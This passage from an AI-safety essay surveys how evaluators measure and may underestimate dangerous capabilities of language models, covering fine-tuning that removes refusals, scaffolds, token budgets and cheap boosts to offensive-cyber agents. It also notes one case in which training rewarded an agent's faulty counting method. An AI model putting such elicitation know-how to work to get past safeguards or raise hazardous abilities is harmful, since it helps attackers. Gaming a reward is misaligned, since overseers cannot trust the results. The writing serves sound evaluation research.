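Deeb and Roger point out that evaluators who rely on relearning speed have no reliable baseline. If a model picks up a skill in 50 steps, that is weak evidence that it already had the skill unless we know how long a similar model would take to learn it for the first time. A good learner may need very few examples of something simple, much as a fluent Spanish speaker can quickly pick up everyday Portuguese without having known it before. Some defences also slow fine-tuning without removing the skill, which would make an old skill look new.

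To measure the information a model absorbs from fine-tuning, Donoway and colleagues calculate how surprised it is by each correct answer, in bits, before it trains on that example. An answer the model considered to have a 1 in 2 chance costs 1 bit, and one it gave a 1 in 32 chance costs 5. They call their measure excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the model's average loss on new examples after training.

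Suppose two models each start at 5 bits of surprise per example and finish at 1 bit after training on ten examples. The first drops to 1 bit after a single example and stays there. Its surprise adds up to 14 bits, and subtracting the final 1 bit for each of the ten examples gives an EDL of 4. The second improves by 0.4 bits with every example, so its surprise adds up to 32 bits and its EDL is 22. Testing the models before and after training would give the same results for both, but the second took in much more information. If the examples had random answers, a model could memorise them, but it wouldn't get better at new ones and its expected EDL would be zero.

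Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical cases to explain when a few examples should be enough. If a model already assigns equal probability to 1,024 possible rules, it has 10 bits of uncertainty, and a single example that fits only one of those rules can remove all of it. For instance, a model given the prompt "What is 2 + 2?" might output "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example can show which kind of reply people want.

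When a task has many unfamiliar parts, however, the examples have to cover every part. If each example shows one of ten equally common parts at random, the model needs about 29 examples on average to see all ten. With fifty parts, it needs about 225. Donoway and colleagues therefore expect the amount learned per example to rise during teaching, as the examples come closer to covering every part, and then fall. They also warn that models learn the format of an answer early, so a sudden improvement at the start may have nothing to do with the underlying skill, and they suggest scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

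EDL improves on a simple count, but it still depends on the training method, and these cases are simplified illustrations. It also can't be used to determine whether a model that picks the right rule from a list of candidates had the ability before fine-tuning. A model that could already follow any of 1,024 rules may have been no more likely to follow the right one than any other.

### A new combination can need very few examples

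Suppose a model can reliably perform each of ten operations but has no information about their correct order. There are 3,628,800 possible orders, so picking the right one takes about 22 bits of information, all of which one complete worked solution contains. After training on that solution, the model might complete the task regularly, but it would have gained that ability from the example, which supplied the order. An evaluator who looked only at the number of training examples would wrongly conclude that the model had the ability all along.

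Changing the task so that it needs steps in a different order would help show whether the model was only copying, as it would with a plan supplied in a prompt. This resembles Deeb and Roger's method of training on some facts and testing on others, but they say their method doesn't suit skills such as programming. Practice at one programming task helps with the next, whereas knowing one historical date doesn't help a model work out another. Practice at combining steps probably carries over to new tasks too, so a model that improves on a second task may have had the general skill before training, or may have just learned it from the first task.

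The result would be easier to interpret if evaluators used the same examples to fine-tune an older or smaller model with similar scores on the separate steps. If both models improve equally fast, the combination may be easy to learn. If only the model being tested improves, it may already have had some of the skill, or it may learn faster. Researchers can reduce this doubt for small models by controlling their original training, but nobody is likely to retrain a frontier model from scratch to do this.

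The number of fine-tuning examples is more useful as a measure of how much effort it takes to get a model to do a task. If a model needs ten examples and a novice can find them, the novice can probably get it to do the hazardous task, whether or not the combination of skills was new to the model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

OpenAI took this practical approach in 2025, before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

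They relied mostly on reinforcement learning and let the model browse the web. They mainly compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. For biology, they also compared it with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI's four biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, finding mistakes in procedures, and questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Most of the improvement from the extra training came from browsing and from no longer refusing to answer. On one test, the released version had scored zero because it refused.

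Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks that required a series of linked steps, neither the model nor o3 succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model, but it didn't help.

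Most of the failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too soon. It had already received a lot of general training in carrying out long tasks, and more examples from one field didn't fix its remaining weaknesses. Fine-tuning on a few hundred solutions therefore doesn't always supply a missing ability to combine steps.

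According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either area, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it would add little to what people could already do with other open models, and OpenAI released it. They hadn't given the other open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Correcting this would make gpt-oss look less exceptional, which supports the decision to release it. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

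OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in the model's original training, yet the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. This seems at odds with the results on filtered data, but O'Brien and colleagues had tried to remove a dangerous subject almost entirely, and a model can probably learn a good deal from half of the usual text.

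These results are specific to a 2025 model, and much stronger models have appeared since. Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolds as a limitation, because earlier researchers had improved performance with software that tracks progress and delegates subtasks to other agents. Such software might have made up for some of the poor time management and early quitting that remained after further training.

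## When tools and scaffolding do the combining

A scaffold can do some of the combining by storing the result of each step, passing it to the next step, and prompting the model for one small piece of the task at a time. A model that passes every component test but fails the whole task without the scaffold may then be able to complete it.

### How a scaffold divides a task

In the simplest agent scaffolds, the model's prompt contains everything that has happened so far, including the files it has read and the results of its commands. This record grows with every step, and models tend to become less accurate as it does. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a scaffold that keeps most of this material out of the prompt. A recursive language model, or RLM, works roughly as follows:

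1. The scaffold stores the user's material as a variable in a programming environment. The main model, called the root, learns how long the material is and how to get at it, but doesn't receive the full text.
2. The root writes code that looks at parts of the material and divides it up.
3. That code calls a language model on each part. Each of these helper calls starts with an empty history, and a short loop can make hundreds of them.
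4. The code stores the helpers' answers and merges them, for example by counting or sorting. The root sees only what the code prints, which the scaffold cuts short if it is too long.
5. The root writes more code if it needs to, then submits an answer.

One run used a list of 6,374 trivia questions, and the task was to say whether more of them had a person or a thing as their answer. The questions weren't labelled by type, so the root's code extracted them, sent them to helpers in batches of 20 for labelling, and counted the labels. It gave the right answer after 321 helper calls.

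Keeping the material outside the prompt and calling helpers from code can raise a model's score a lot. In another test, GPT-5 had to list all the pairs of users who met certain conditions, which meant comparing nearly every entry in a text with every other. The text fitted easily into its prompt, but GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 28.4 in a scaffold that could call helpers but kept the text in the prompt. As the root of an RLM, which kept the text outside the prompt and called the smaller GPT-5-mini from code, it scored 58.0. A task cost $0.16 on average with GPT-5 alone and $0.33 with the RLM.

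### Familiar pieces of an unfamiliar task

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) offer an explanation of why this works. They call a task "locally in-distribution" when the model can handle the prompt in every call, even if the task as a whole is unlike anything it has practised. "In-distribution" usually means similar to the training data, but they use it loosely for any prompt that a model can reasonably answer. For example, a list of 6,374 questions may be too much for the model, but it can handle a batch of 20.

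The idea is close to component coverage. A scaffold can turn high coverage into success on the whole task, provided the root finds a good way to divide it. Defined this loosely, the claim is partly true almost automatically, because a model will probably complete a task made only of calls it can handle. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the helpers separately. After training, helpers labelled 85.6% of questions correctly on short versions of the trivia task and 83.7% on versions eight times longer.

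They also give a formula for how much performance can drop between training tasks and new ones. If scores run from 0 to 1, then

score on new tasks ≥ 1 − t − r − h

Here t is how far the training score falls short of 1, r measures how differently the root behaves on the new tasks, and h is how much the results of the same root behavior change on those tasks. If t is 0.05, r is 0.10 and h is 0.05, the score on the new tasks is at least 0.80. A root that writes the same good program every time can still fail if its helpers can't do the new work.

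How much the helpers' errors matter depends on the task. At 83.7% accuracy, they would mislabel about a thousand of the 6,374 questions, but the root could still identify the more common label. Errors would matter much more in a hazardous task where each step needs the exact result of the previous one.

### Short training tasks and long tests

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of running Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights:

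- The plain model received all the material in its prompt.
- Pi, a publicly available coding agent, kept the material in a file. It could use a command line and call helpers, but it had to write out each request to a helper itself.
- A version of CodeAct, a scaffold in which the model acts by writing code, stored the material as a variable but had no helpers.
- The RLM stored the material as a variable and could call helpers from code.

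They trained each one with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, they trained on texts of at most 64,000 tokens and tested on texts of 2 to 4 million. The table gives scores out of 100 on the long versions of four tasks, before and after training on the short versions of all six.

| Set-up | Finding hidden passages | Following links in a network | Counting labels | Matching pairs |
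|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0 → 1 | 8 → 8 | 32 → 32 | 24 → 28 |
| Pi | 13 → 33 | 17 → 12 | 20 → 20 | 0 → 1 |
| CodeAct without helpers | 0 → 56 | 14 → 84 | 14 → 0 | 10 → 34 |
| RLM | 2 → 88 | 30 → 98 | 32 → 60 | 18 → 75 |

On the two remaining tasks, the trained RLM beat the trained plain model by only 3 and 10 points. The test sets had 20 to 115 problems, and the scores come from the best version saved during each run, so small differences mean little, but most of the differences in the table are large.

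CodeAct did well when ordinary code could solve the problem. A program that follows links in a network works just as well on a file several times larger. But ordinary code can't judge whether the answer to a trivia question is a person, and without helpers the trained model scored zero at counting labels.

Pi used its helpers badly. In one training run, it asked a helper to count the lines labelled "numeric value" in a file, and then the lines with another label, although the questions in the file had no labels. The helper reported 12 and 1. The answer based on those figures happened to be right, so training rewarded this faulty method with full marks. On a file eight times longer, Pi made the same two requests, received the same two numbers, and got the answer wrong.

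### The same plan in a different subject

A plan for dividing up a task may also work on a different subject. After training on tweets, an RLM ranked 300 conversations between people and AI systems by how clearly the AI insisted that a role it was playing was its real identity. It wrote nearly the same program as it had for ranking 300 tweets by whether they accused a Gulf monarchy of duplicity. Both programs had a helper score each item and then sorted the items by score, and only the instructions to the helpers depended on the subject.

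In three such tests, training on the six short tasks raised the RLM's scores from 36 to 56, from 12 to 30, and from 7 to 19. The plain model gained at most 4 points on any test. A score of 19 is still poor, but practice at dividing up tasks clearly carried over to some extent, much as practice at combining text functions had helped Yuan and colleagues' model with Countdown.

The benefit was smaller when the new tasks had a different structure. Across eight harder benchmarks, the same short-task training raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, by only 2.4 points in the RLM scaffold. Zhang and colleagues therefore had Anthropic's Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark, propose a program for solving them, and build artificial tasks that the program would also solve. They then collected successful runs in which a model received the program as a hint, and fine-tuned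 Qwen3.8-27B on those runs.

The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5 on the eight benchmarks, 26.9% higher than the original model's 46.1 in the same scaffold. It used about half as many tokens as the original and called helpers in 97% of its runs, compared with 43% for the original. But Opus had designed the training with these benchmarks in mind, so the gain doesn't show how well RLM-27B would do on a kind of task nobody had anticipated.

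Another of their experiments closely resembles the running case. They took 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into sequences of four, where the model had to solve each task to see the next. If its successes were independent, it should have completed about 90% of the sequences, but it completed only 55.2%, even with a second attempt at each task.

In the next experiment, the model could hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself. Explaining this option in the prompt lowered the success rate to 47.2%. Fine-tuning the model on artificial examples of such handoffs raised it to 77.5%, but the same fine-tuning lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 19.3% to 9.9%. So if adding a feature to a scaffold doesn't improve results, an evaluator can't rule out that it would help once the model is trained to use it.

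### Where the gain comes from

A model that succeeds only inside a scaffold may be relying on its own skills, on knowledge or planning that the scaffold's author wrote into the scaffold, or on the extra computation from many calls. Evaluators can test for each by changing one thing at a time.

Putting a weaker model in the same scaffold can show how much depends on the model's skills. If the weaker model does just as well as a strong one, the scaffold is probably supplying most of the plan. The RLM scaffold raised Qwen3.8-27B's average on the eight benchmarks from 30.5 to 46.1 before any extra training, but lowered Qwen3-30B's from 22.6 to 15.3, so the gain depended on how well the model could already use the scaffold.

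Evaluators can see how much a scaffold's author contributed by putting the same model in a generic scaffold, or by trying the specialised scaffold on tasks its author didn't have in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the puzzle-game benchmark, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game without a scaffold and 97.1% with a hand-built one. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The official leaderboard excludes such scaffolds because the benchmark is meant to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the scaffold's designers.

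*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) suggests testing a model with increasing amounts of help, from an open instruction, through lists of skills, to a fully scripted procedure that the model only has to carry out. With only the open instruction, the model has to discover the method itself. In the running case, the least help the original model needs to succeed would indicate how much planning someone else has to supply.

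By this standard, the RLM is fairly generic. Its code contains no plan for counting trivia questions, and when Zhang and colleagues removed a long prompt telling the root to plan and delegate, the results changed little on five of the six tasks. RLM-27B is harder to classify, because its plans came from Opus 5.5 but training has moved them into its weights. In a comparison of scaffolds, those plans would now count as the model's own skill. This seems right for safety purposes, since anyone with the weights also has the plans.

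Extra computation is the easiest source of improvement to overlook. The right comparison gives the model the same amount of computation without the new scaffold, to use for repeated attempts or longer reasoning. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for models that repeatedly revised their own scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models averaged 68.2% with the starting scaffold. They averaged 67.4% after revising it, but 72.3% when they kept it, made five attempts and chose the best one themselves. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, however, revising the scaffold for each game beat refining the attempts in a fixed scaffold by 80% with the same amount of computation.

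Teams of agents often look better than they are for the same reason. *PACE* (2026) collects 474 comparisons between teams and a single agent that could make several attempts or had a matching budget. The teams did about 4 points worse on average. They helped with financial searches that could run in parallel but did worse at planning and software tasks whose steps had to happen in order. The running case also has ordered steps, so adding agents might help less than keeping better track of results.

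Computation alone probably doesn't explain the RLM's results. With GPT-5, the score on the pairs task rose from almost nothing to 58 while the cost roughly doubled, and RLM-27B did better than its predecessor while using fewer tokens. A useful check would be to give the plain models as many attempts as the same money would buy.

These comparisons can show which ingredients a success needed, but not how much each one contributed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of agents that reproduce published research, concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable". A scaffold limits which approaches a model can use, and the model determines how well it uses them. The RLM scaffold raised one Qwen model's score by 15.6 points and lowered another's by 7.3, so its contribution can't be given as a single figure.

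### Does the capability belong to the model or the system?

On one view, the capability belongs to the whole system. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) take this position in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, pointing out that a scaffold provides tools and lasting memory that changes to the weights alone don't supply. On this view, an evaluator who tested only the model hasn't tested the system that can complete the hazardous task. Capability thresholds that refer to "tool-augmented" models suggest the same view.

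Studies disagree about how much the choice of scaffold matters. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) finds that a typical model's scores on a public leaderboard for programming agents varied by 15.6 points between scaffolds. But when Vats and Golev tested two recent models with three general-purpose scaffolds in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, success rates differed by at most 8 points, while the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. The choice among general-purpose scaffolds may therefore affect an attacker's costs more than what they can achieve.

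The opposing view is that the capability belongs to the model, because scaffolds are cheap and often public. The code for both Pi and the RLM is free to download, so a person with a model's weights can quickly assemble the rest. *Schema* (2026) makes a similar argument about ARC-AGI-3. With the scaffold it describes, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed all 25 public games using 57% as many actions as people needed. The paper concludes that such models can already understand unfamiliar environments but need the right scaffold to use that ability. If so, a low score without a scaffold mostly reflects poor elicitation, and METR's measurements of what scaffolds add are relevant to how far that score can be trusted.

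Suppose an expert writes a scaffold that lists the steps of the hazardous task in order, calls the original model only to carry out individual steps, and checks each result. The expert has then done the combining, as they would have by putting the complete plan in a prompt. If weaker models succeed in the same scaffold, it is misleading to call this a capability of the original model, and more accurate to call it a capability of the system that includes both the model and the scaffold.

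The model's developer still has reason to worry, because once the expert publishes the scaffold, a novice can pair it with any model that has the component skills. There is no limit to how many such systems people could build, and the builders may never test them. A developer that has tested only its own product therefore needs to know how useful its model would be as part of someone else's.

The model view is much stronger when the model writes the scaffold. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) notes that 78% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's losses in a chess competition came from illegal moves. Using feedback from the games, Flash wrote code that prevented illegal moves in 145 text-based games, and with this code it outperformed the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro. Anyone with Flash, a general coding tool and similar feedback could have produced the same result, so it makes more sense to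 say that Flash could already play at this level, given those resources, than to call Flash and its code a new system.

Models can't yet reliably build their own scaffolds. Lehmann and Vahdati had models build scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 from a nearly empty starting point in 27 runs, and scores ranged from zero to near the maximum. Two rounds of revision raised scores by 8.4 points on the five games that provided feedback but by only 2.8 on twenty others, a gain too small to distinguish from no improvement. Some current models had already scored 100 with scaffolds that people helped design, so the results with the models' own scaffolds understated what those models could do with expert help.

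Feedback also helps a model improve its own scaffold. In the study by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench fell from 75.3% to 69.7% after it revised its scaffold without test cases to check its work. As with reinforcement learning, a model could therefore improve its scaffold more easily for breaking into a computer than for a laboratory procedure, because the results are easier to check.

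The model's rating should therefore cover what it can do in good generic scaffolds and in scaffolds it writes itself. If a scaffold contains an expert's plan, evaluators should test the combined system. If the original model in the running case could have written the scaffold that made it succeed, the evaluators missed an ability it already had. To find out, they would need to let it try writing the scaffold several times, because a single attempt could have produced one of the scaffolds that scored zero.

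## How large the elicitation gap is

If a better scaffold can turn failure into success, any score an evaluator reports may be too low. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the best score a specified actor could get with a specified amount of effort.

### Defining the gap

Let S(m) be a model's true success rate on some kind of task when people use method m, which could be a prompt, a number of attempts, a scaffold, a fine-tuning run or a mixture of these. Let c(m) be what the method costs in money, computing and expertise. If the evaluators used method m₀, the gap at budget B is

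gap(B) = max{S(m) : c(m) ≤ B} − S(m₀)

A larger budget adds methods to the list without removing any, so the gap can grow with the budget but can't shrink. A reported gap of 8 points therefore means little unless we know the budget.

Evaluators can't try every elicitation method, so their tests give only a lower bound on the gap. Suppose a model scores 30% in the evaluators' usual set-up, and 33%, 35% and 38% in three others. The gap is at least 8 points, but an untried method might reach 60%. Trying more methods can raise the lower bound, but an upper bound also requires an argument about the untried methods. The estimated lower bound may itself be too high, because the best of several noisy scores is probably a lucky one. Evaluators can correct for this by testing the best-scoring method again on new tasks.

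The gap is usually much larger for a whole task than for its parts because errors build up over a chain of steps. If a better prompt raises success on each of ten independent steps from 90% to 97%, the gap is 7 points per step but about 39 points on the whole task.

### Training compute as a common unit

Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If developers trained a model with compute C and would have needed C′ to reach the improved score by training alone, the gain is C′/C.

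Davidson and colleagues calculated this from other researchers' published results. Most of the methods they studied were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and some more than 20 times. When a method needed fine-tuning, this typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Their examples cover all the main ways to improve a model:

- Prompting a model to reason step by step was worth more than 9 times the training compute on many benchmarks.
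- Allowing a small model a million attempts at each programming problem instead of a thousand was worth more than 100 times, provided that other software chose which answers to submit.
- A scaffold that searched through possible actions was worth more than 10 times on a programming test, but used about 80 times as much computing per problem.
- Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine was worth more than 20 times on questions about facts, mathematics and dates.

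Some of the estimates are hard to believe. On one mathematics benchmark, fine-tuning on scientific papers and choosing the most common of many answers were together estimated to help as much as multiplying training compute by 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues point out that a huge figure may only mean that extra training does little for that benchmark. Training compute is also a poor unit for many agent tasks, because a model without a scaffold can't do them at all, however much training it has had.

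Suppose a developer tests a model and estimates that reaching a danger threshold would take four times the training compute. The developer treats this factor of four as a safety margin, much as some policies have used a fourfold increase in compute to trigger new tests. Then someone finds an enhancement that improves performance on the relevant tasks as much as five times the training compute would, so the model now performs like one trained with 25% more compute than the threshold requires. Training a model with four times the compute would have cost four times as much as the original. If the enhancement cost 1% as much as the original, it took the model past the threshold for one four-hundredth of that price.

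Two smaller enhancements might do the same. If each improves the model as much as 2.5 times the training compute would, and their effects multiply, together they are worth 6.25 times the compute. But Davidson and colleagues suspect that the effects of methods for improving performance on the same task overlap. If the second enhancement is worth only 1.5 times once the first is in place, the total is 3.75 times and the model stays just below the threshold.

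Using more computing to run the model can also use up the margin. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the computing needs roughly 25 times as much computing per task to perform equally well. At that rate, an attacker could make up a factor of four in training by using about seven times as much computing per task. This ratio varies, though, because larger models make better use of extra tokens on long, hard tasks. MIRI also found that performance levels off after a certain number of tokens, so an attacker can't make up for less training this way indefinitely.

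### What the developer and outsiders each added

In a 2024 study, METR measured separately how much a developer's own training improved a model and how much outsiders could add. It built agents on several versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran them on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a server or researching an answer online.

GPT-4 scored 5% in a basic scaffold after only its initial training on text. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further, scored 30% in the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but this 8-point increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

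METR took this as tentative evidence that outsiders can't easily add much once a developer has trained a model competently to act as an agent. But METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the version without further training, so it may have overstated OpenAI's contribution. It may also have underestimated what outsiders could do, because it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service and didn't try some obvious techniques. Two publicly available agent scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one, so a careless choice of scaffold can also widen the gap.

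The GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens per task. Newer models can make use of far more.

### Bigger budgets and repeated attempts

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human expert time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For the best models, this rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. Older models gained less from the larger budget, so tests with a fixed token limit seem to understate newer models' abilities by more.

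AISI also found that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a person. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested could finish its 32-step simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. The model in the running case might pass every component test within a modest token limit and fail the whole task only because it ran out of tokens.

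In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper behind some of these findings, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of bigger budgets and repeated answers separately. They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, always in the same simple scaffold. Each model could submit up to 999 answers to a problem. In half the runs, the scaffold reported whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

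| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| TerminalBench (command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
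| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The figures are averages across models and both kinds of run. We can't add the last two columns, because models used some of the larger budget to submit more answers. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models.

The table shows tiny gains on the two software benchmarks because McFadyen and colleagues measured only the improvement beyond the token limits in published tests, which sometimes already allow 7.3 million or 16 million tokens. AISI's own summary reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. The size of the gap therefore depends on how many tokens the original test allowed as well as on the model.

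On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback on which answers were right and 9.3 points without it. But the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores on most benchmarks fell. An attacker who can't check answers also wouldn't know which one to use, so the larger figures overstate what that person could achieve.

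On TerminalBench and AISI's hacking challenges, every model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so even these large budgets give only lower bounds on what the models can do. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Two cost studies show a similar contrast. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks based on real software flaws, raising the limit from $5 to $10 per task increased Claude Opus 4.5's score from 11.0% to 19.2%. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that more spending also helped agents with hacking challenges, but did not meaningfully improve their results on a test of defensive work.

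### How cheaply people can raise cyber scores

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, which would cost less than $36. They assumed the attacker had no stronger model to learn from and no outside help. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, and on a single attempt solved 58% of 36 test challenges from a competition for high-school students.

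More attempts and longer attempts both helped, but with diminishing returns. Having the model revise its prompt after each failure worked best. Within the $36 budget, this raised the score by more than 40% of its starting value, to above 81%, and used only slightly more computing than simply trying again.

Wei and colleagues also improved the model's results by fine-tuning it on 33 of its own successful attempts at other challenges. But when they trained it for longer, its solutions became less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. The model could also improve its own scaffold, though the results were erratic.

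The improvement of more than 40% comes from making several attempts instead of one, so it applies only where an attacker can try again after failing. An attacker can do this with a protected file they have copied, but a login page may lock them out. In that case, Wei and colleagues think the attacker must do most of the work beforehand by fine-tuning the model or redesigning its scaffold, which takes more computing. The elicitation gap can therefore be very different for the two targets, even with the same model and the same $36.

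Skilled people with more time have found larger gaps. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that researchers reached 92% on the same high-school challenges after five weeks of improving their agents, compared with an earlier published best of 40%. On another benchmark, changes to the agent raised success from 5% to 100% on one type of software flaw and from 24% to 76% on another. Some of the difference between two teams' published results may come from using different models. Once a score reaches 100%, the benchmark can't show whether a better method exists.

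Scaffolds may matter less than they did. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the best outside scaffolds raised average success on a software benchmark by almost 40% in late 2024, compared with the strongest models in a minimal scaffold. The difference later narrowed. AISI can't tell whether this is because newer models need less help, because scores were approaching the benchmark's ceiling, or because scaffold builders hadn't caught up with the newest models. It also warns that its tests may understate what models can do, since its researchers often can't fine-tune them and don't always build special scaffolds.

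The developer can also keep training a model after outsiders test it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before. Anyone relying on the earlier result would have underestimated the newer version, which has the same name.

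### How much effort is enough?

These estimates range from almost nothing to 95 points, so evaluators can't add a standard correction to their scores and have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind sets the goal of finding what a motivated bad actor could probably get from a model. But it sees "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do, because some further improvement is always possible. It considers putting in more effort than attackers would, judges this "likely too conservative", and leaves the question open.

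Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, is more willing to ask for this extra effort. Its *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that elicitation can give an upper bound on what people could do with a model if the red team, which plays the attackers, is more capable than the attackers it represents. For example, a red team of 100 skilled, full-time contractors probably has more people and more expertise than all the lone terrorists likely to attempt an attack.

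The disagreement is partly about what each side wants to establish. Evaluators who want a reasonable estimate of what one attacker could achieve can match that attacker's effort, but they need more effort to support a claim that no attacker will do better. If nine groups of attackers search independently for a good method, each with the same skill and effort as the red team, the red team has a one in ten chance of finding the best one. The attackers' best method might be only slightly better, though, so the difference matters only if it takes the model past the threshold.

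Attackers can also learn from everyone else's progress. Redwood Research acknowledges that a red team can't match the whole community of people who publish better scaffolds and training methods. It proposes treating each evaluation as valid only for current conditions and repeating it as methods improve. A developer that keeps the model on its own secure servers can respond if a later test finds a dangerous capability. If the developer has published the weights, it can still repeat the test, but it can't take the model back. I think this justifies much more effort on evaluation before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model as an online service.

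Several proposals would give evaluators a practical stopping rule. Wei and colleagues want evaluators to keep increasing the number and length of attempts until scores stop rising, and to publish evidence of the plateau. AISI is working on a similar idea, the "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which extra computing no longer lets a model solve new tasks. Such a rule works for quantities that evaluators can increase smoothly, such as tokens. It is much less informative about scaffolds or training methods, because scores can stay flat for months until someone finds a better one.

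Irregular suggests using the average cost per success instead, which AISI presents as a way to choose a token limit. If 100 attempts cost $10 each and 5 succeed, each success costs $200. Very short attempts rarely succeed, so the cost per success starts high. It falls as attempts get longer, then rises again as models spend more tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker on a budget would probably choose the limit where the cost per success is lowest. But an attacker who needs to succeed only once, and expects to gain millions from it, may be willing to spend far more.

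Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available methods, still treating the result as a lower bound, and introducing stronger safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level. This seems the most sensible approach when a mistake could do serious harm, because extra testing can account for existing methods and the safety margin for methods that people will invent later.

### What published evaluations leave out

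Readers can't judge the gap if a study doesn't report how it tested the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that tested language models, mostly in applied fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. It had the full text of 524 papers on models that can reason before answering, and only 21.2% of these report whether the reasoning was switched on.

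Gringras and Salahshoor also compared the models in the papers with the best publicly available models at the time of testing, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The typical paper's best model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. Most of the papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers with both a stated date and a score on the index, the typical difference was only 3.52 points.

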